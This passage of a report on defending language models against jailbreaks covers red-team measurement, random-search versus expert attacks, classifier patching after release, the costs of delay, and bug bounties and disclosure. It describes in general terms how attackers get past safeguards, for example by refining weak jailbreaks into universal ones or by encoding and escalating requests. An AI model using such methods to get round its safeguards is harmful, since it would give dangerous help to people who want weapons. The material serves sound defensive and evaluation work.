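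The attempts also have to be independent. If a team sends 1,000 prompts that a script made from 10 templates, and all the prompts from one template succeed or fail together, the team has in effect made only 10 attempts, and the upper bound is 26%. This is another reason to check for shared templates within the held-out family as well as between the test and training data.

FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 comes from the same rule. It is a lower limit, at 95% confidence, on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by this method, but a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the average were exactly $14,200 and each attack had the same small chance of being universal, about one attacker in ten would succeed for under $1,500. The same limit applies to every combination of model and domain in which the random search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, so it can't show which is the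 most secure.

### What the expert added

The expert's attacks were universal far more often than the random ones, but both sets tended to work best on the same combinations of model and domain. FAR.AI ranked the ten combinations of these two models and the five domains by each set's average ASR, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.93. Its researchers conclude that the expert exploited weak points that random search had already exposed, rather than finding new ones.

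This suggests that a team with a limited budget should run the random search first, since it needs little skilled labour and would have identified nearly the same weak subjects. The expert's time is then better spent finding out how serious each weakness is. Random search alone would have made Gemini 3.1 Pro look much safer than Grok 4.5, but the gap between them was smaller when the expert attacked.

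The comparison is less useful for deciding which attack families to prioritise, because the correlation is between subjects. It is also based on only ten points. Both sets used the same 67 techniques, so the expert could not invent new ones. A red-teamer with complete freedom might find weaknesses that random search can't.

The effect of each technique is the more useful result for attack families. Techniques appear independently of each other in the random set, so a team can measure a technique's effect by comparing the attack success rate (ASR) of attacks with and without it. The five techniques that the expert favoured most relative to random search all raised the ASR. Five that the expert left out had almost no effect or lowered it. Some techniques helped across models and subjects, but others helped only in a few, so a team should repeat this comparison on its own model.

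### Why public tests disagree

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, while the Claude study confirmed 620 harmful answers from the same model. Both results can be right, because an attack that works on 5% of requests produces many harmful answers but falls far below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. Only 17 of the 620 answers came from fixed disguises, the kind of attack closest to FAR.AI's. The Claude study also covered a wider range of topics, with ten broad categories of harm. In the category closest to FAR.AI's cyber domain, TAP succeeded on 0.6% of requests and persuasion on none.

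MLCommons's AILuminate jailbreak benchmark reports a Resilience Gap, which is how much worse a system does under attack than on its ordinary safety test. All 39 models it tested did worse under attack. A model can have a smaller gap than another and still be less safe on both tests. For example, a hypothetical model that gives safe answers to 95% of plain requests and 80% of disguised ones has a gap of 15 points, while one that scores 75% and 70% has a gap of only 5 points.

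A developer could calculate a second gap, between the attack families it trained on and those it held out, using the same requests and attacker's budget for both. Outside testers can't calculate this gap because they don't know what was in the training data. The developer could tell an evaluator in confidence which families it held out, which would let the evaluator calculate the gap without the developer having to publish a list of its weaknesses.

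## Changing priorities after release

Held-out attack families only approximate the attacks people will invent. After release, the team starts to find real ones through bug bounties, public forums and its own logs. For each new jailbreak, the team has to decide whether to patch the system now or wait for the next training run, and whether its priorities are still right.

### From a report to a patch

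The team first tries to reproduce the jailbreak on the version people are using. A few failed attempts prove little, because a jailbreak that works on 10% of attempts has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row, but only about a 4% chance of failing 30 times in a row. The team should also try the technique on other harmful requests to see whether it works for one question or for a whole subject.

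The next step is to score the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic proposes to base its response speed on this score and to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately in the worst cases. A weak jailbreak can still be an early sign of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes an automated system that government testers used to refine a less effective jailbreak into a universal one.

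The team then has to decide whether the jailbreak belongs to a known family or a new one. Running an experiment is more reliable than reading the prompt. The team can generate fresh examples of the closest known family, leaving out the new jailbreak, and retrain a trial copy of its safeguard classifier on them. If the trial copy blocks the new jailbreak, the old training data probably had too few examples of that family. If the jailbreak still gets through, the team should treat it as a new family and train on examples of it.

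A classifier update is usually the quickest fix. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Developers can update a separate classifier much more often. They should also add the attack family to the next training run if the update blocks many harmless requests, or if the same model runs in products without the classifier. Some attacks need a new defence. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that adjusting a classifier often takes 1 to 10 days, while attacks that reveal a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months to fix.

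Before releasing the patch, the team has to retest older attack families, because a classifier can lose some earlier protection as it learns from new examples. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that learned ten kinds of attack in turn and blocked every test prompt from each one when tested just after learning it. The paper also claims that the classifier kept its earlier protection, but those scores don't test this. To check the claim, a team would have to rerun the tests for all the earlier attacks after the last update.

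### Building a patch from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) was the first study of this approach. The researchers assumed that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak only after the model has answered. They chose six kinds of attack, including encoding, gradual escalation and automated rewriting. For each attack, a language model started from as few as one successful example and generated up to 1,000 variants aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers used these variants and a set of harmless prompts to build five defences, which they tested on three models.

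| Defence | How it works | Performance on altered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Retrains a safeguard classifier on the variants | Best of the five |
| Few-shot guard | Shows the classifier the five most similar known attacks | Held up better than the next two |
| Text patterns | Blocks prompts that match patterns written by a model | Lost much of its effect |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on a numerical summary of each prompt | Lost much of its effect |
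| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder about safety to the user's prompt | Sometimes better than on the original attacks |

With one example of each attack, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate (ASR) more than 240-fold on new prompts from the same six attacks, and more than 15-fold on altered versions. Adding variants lowered the guard's average ASR across both tests from 12% with none to about 1.3% with 1,000 per attack.

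The altered attacks were edits of known ones, such as the same request in a different code. They resemble the repaired prompts that people post after a patch, so the 15-fold reduction is weak evidence of how well the guard would handle a new family of attacks. Over-refusal rose only slightly, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection.

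### Later tests of fast patching

Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked one of its earlier systems. It generated variants from the earlier half of the prompts and tested the new classifier on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one or two hours, although deploying it could add days.

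This confirms that the method can work on attacks written by people, and that training isn't the main source of delay. But the people who wrote the second half of the prompts weren't attacking the new classifier, so the test doesn't show how quickly they would have found a way around it. The patch also raised false blocks on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks it could reduce these false blocks by adding more harmless biology to the training data.

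Piet and colleagues studied a longer period, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but its miss rate rose to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it weekly on its own labels reduced the overall miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts. This worked as well as retraining on human labels.

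Self-labelling works only if attacks change gradually. If the detector labels a completely new attack as harmless, it will then be trained on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues therefore built a separate monitor that starts with prompts that drew a harmful answer. It replaces the harmful request in each prompt with ten others, and flags the prompt if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. The monitor missed more jailbreaks overall than the detector, but it caught some new automated attacks that the detector missed.

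The gradual change may partly reflect how the researchers built the dataset. They simulated about three-quarters of the jailbreak traffic from votes on a website where people shared prompts, and they assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses records from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players wrote instructions for a language model to guard an account and used prompt injection to break into other accounts. Players could respond to each other's defences. After a player changed a defence that had failed, the success rate of attacks from the same family as the one that broke it fell by 24.5 percentage points against that player, relative to other defenders. This suggests that patches help against real people, but the figure leaves out attackers who switched to another family.

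Patching from outside reports also creates a risk. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that hostile reports can corrupt the data used to train the patch. A team should check the generated training examples before using them, and keep a separate set of harmless and harmful prompts for testing every update.

### What a delay costs

In a hypothetical case, a new jailbreak produces 20 harmful successes a day. If the team waits 90 days for the next training run, the total is 1,800 successes. If the team releases a patch after three days and the patch keeps working, the total is 60.

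If the patch also blocks 0.1% of the service's million harmless requests a day, it adds 1,000 false blocks a day, or 87,000 over the remaining 87 days. It prevents 1,740 successful attacks over the same period, so it is worthwhile only if the average successful attack does more harm than 50 false blocks.

Attackers may also find a way around the patch. Under the table's assumptions, this takes them ten days, and each new patch takes three days and adds another 1,000 false blocks a day.

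| What happens over 90 days | Harmful successes | Extra false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The team waits for retraining | 1,800 | 0 |
| The first patch holds | 60 | 87,000 |
| The first patch holds, and after two weeks the team narrows it to remove 90% of the false blocks | 60 | 21,300 |
| Attackers get around the first patch and the team doesn't respond | 1,600 | 87,000 |
| Attackers get around every patch and the team responds each time | 420 | 336,000 |

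In the fourth row, a single patch that the team never revisits prevents only 200 successful attacks. Repeated patching prevents 1,380, but each patch wrongly blocks about 240 harmless requests. The team can reduce these false blocks by periodically replacing the accumulated patches with one classifier trained on all the attacks and on harmless requests that resemble them.

Starting with a broad patch and narrowing it later can also be sensible when a more precise one would take longer to build. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company released the model with a very broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting its rules to allow more harmless uses. The alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months.

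If attackers take *a* days to get around each patch and the team takes *r* days to respond, a working jailbreak is available for *r*/(*r* + *a*) of the time. With ten days to get around a patch and three to respond, that is 3/13, or 23%. Anthropic expected in 2025 that highly effective public jailbreaks for dangerous weapons questions would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. With a three-day response, staying within the one-in-five limit requires that each replacement take attackers at least 12 days to find, and the one-in-ten limit requires at least 27. Meeting the expectation therefore depends on making new jailbreaks hard to find as well as patching them quickly.

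### When preparation matters more

All these calculations count from the day somebody reports the jailbreak. If attackers use it privately for 60 days before the team finds out, and the team then takes three days to patch it, the attacks succeed 1,260 times. Patching it in one day would prevent only 40 of those successes.

Anthropic considers it unlikely that someone planning a weapons attack would find or buy an effective private jailbreak long before bounty hunters and other researchers discovered it. In a public challenge against an earlier version of its classifiers, 339 people got past the safeguards on the first of eight questions, but only four got past them on all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. This is strong evidence that casual attackers would struggle, but a well-funded group could easily spend 50 hours and would have no reason to report what it found.

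Fast response also works badly when one success is enough to cause serious harm, and Peng and colleagues say that relying on it alone may then be inadequate. In arguing for its safeguards, Anthropic assumes that people trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a patch could interrupt them. If a jailbreak works on one day in ten, a project that needs help on 30 days would take about 300 days, but someone who needs a single answer can get it on the first day the jailbreak works. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need relatively little help.

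For harms of this kind, a team should put more of its reserve into varied training before release and less into responding afterwards. It may also need to limit access to the dangerous capability until the defences have passed stronger tests.

### Bounties and disclosure

A bounty programme can help a team learn about an attack sooner, but the rewards influence what people look for. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, paying more for those that worked on more questions and produced better answers. This gives researchers much less reason to look for a jailbreak that extracts one dangerous answer, even though one answer may sometimes be enough to cause harm.

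A lack of bounty reports about a family of attacks is weak evidence that the model resists them. A team can offer temporary rewards for the families it knows least about, or for narrow jailbreaks on the most harmful tasks. It should record changes to rewards, since a rise in reports after a reward increase may reflect more searching rather than more attacks.

Outside bounty programmes, researchers often have nowhere suitable to report a jailbreak. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, wrote in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper e-mailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

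OpenAI and Anthropic pay bounties for reports of weapons jailbreaks, but participants must sign agreements that restrict what they can disclose, even after a fix. It is unclear whether someone who signs can warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks is unpaid, but it requires no such agreement and lets researchers contact other affected developers.

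Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year, publish their scoring rules, and allow researchers to warn governments and other developers. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company at once, and publish how long fixes take. Software security has had a coordination centre of this kind since 1988. A safety team would benefit mainly by learning about attacks on other companies' models before people tried them on its own models.

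Wider disclosure can also spread working attacks. In the game Tensor Trust, players could read the full text of every attack against them. Within a week, they reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defences, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks they hadn't received. The game rewarded attacking, so the rate would probably be lower among people who receive security reports. Chen and colleagues suggest testing reports that describe the technique without including the attack's full text. This is compatible with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, under which researchers would keep full prompts confidential but could publish a general account after a fix or a waiting period.

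### When to rank the families again

Most attacks reported after release require a patch but not a change in the team's priorities. The team should decide before release which changes would make it reconsider its whole ranking of attacks. Otherwise, it may explain those changes away later or reorganise its work around one well-publicised jailbreak.

A rise in new families is one such change. In the earlier Good–Turing example, 12 families appeared exactly once in 400 reports. An increase to 15 in the next 400 reports could easily be due to chance, but an increase to 30 would be much less likely to be. The team can also keep an unchanged copy of its launch classifier and run it on recent attacks. If it misses many more than it did at launch, as the fixed detector did in Piet and colleagues' study, the old training data no longer represent what people are sending.

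Teams also need to rank attacks again when a model becomes more capable. An attack that used to produce useless answers may now give an expert real help, and the new model may decode requests that the old one couldn't. In its 2025 report, Anthropic commits to reviewing its safeguards before it releases a substantially different model, puts an existing one into a new kind of product, or offers access that makes safeguards harder to enforce. The report also lists warning signs outside the model, such as jailbreaks selling for more than Anthropic pays in bounties. If a change could seriously weaken the case for its safeguards, the company commits to investigating and acting within 30 days.

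Poor forecasts are another reason to revisit the ranking. A team whose forecasts score worse than simple base rates over 20 or 30 questions should stop using them to divide the budget until it finds out why. Attackers may have changed their behaviour, or the team may only have changed its detector or how it counts combined prompts.
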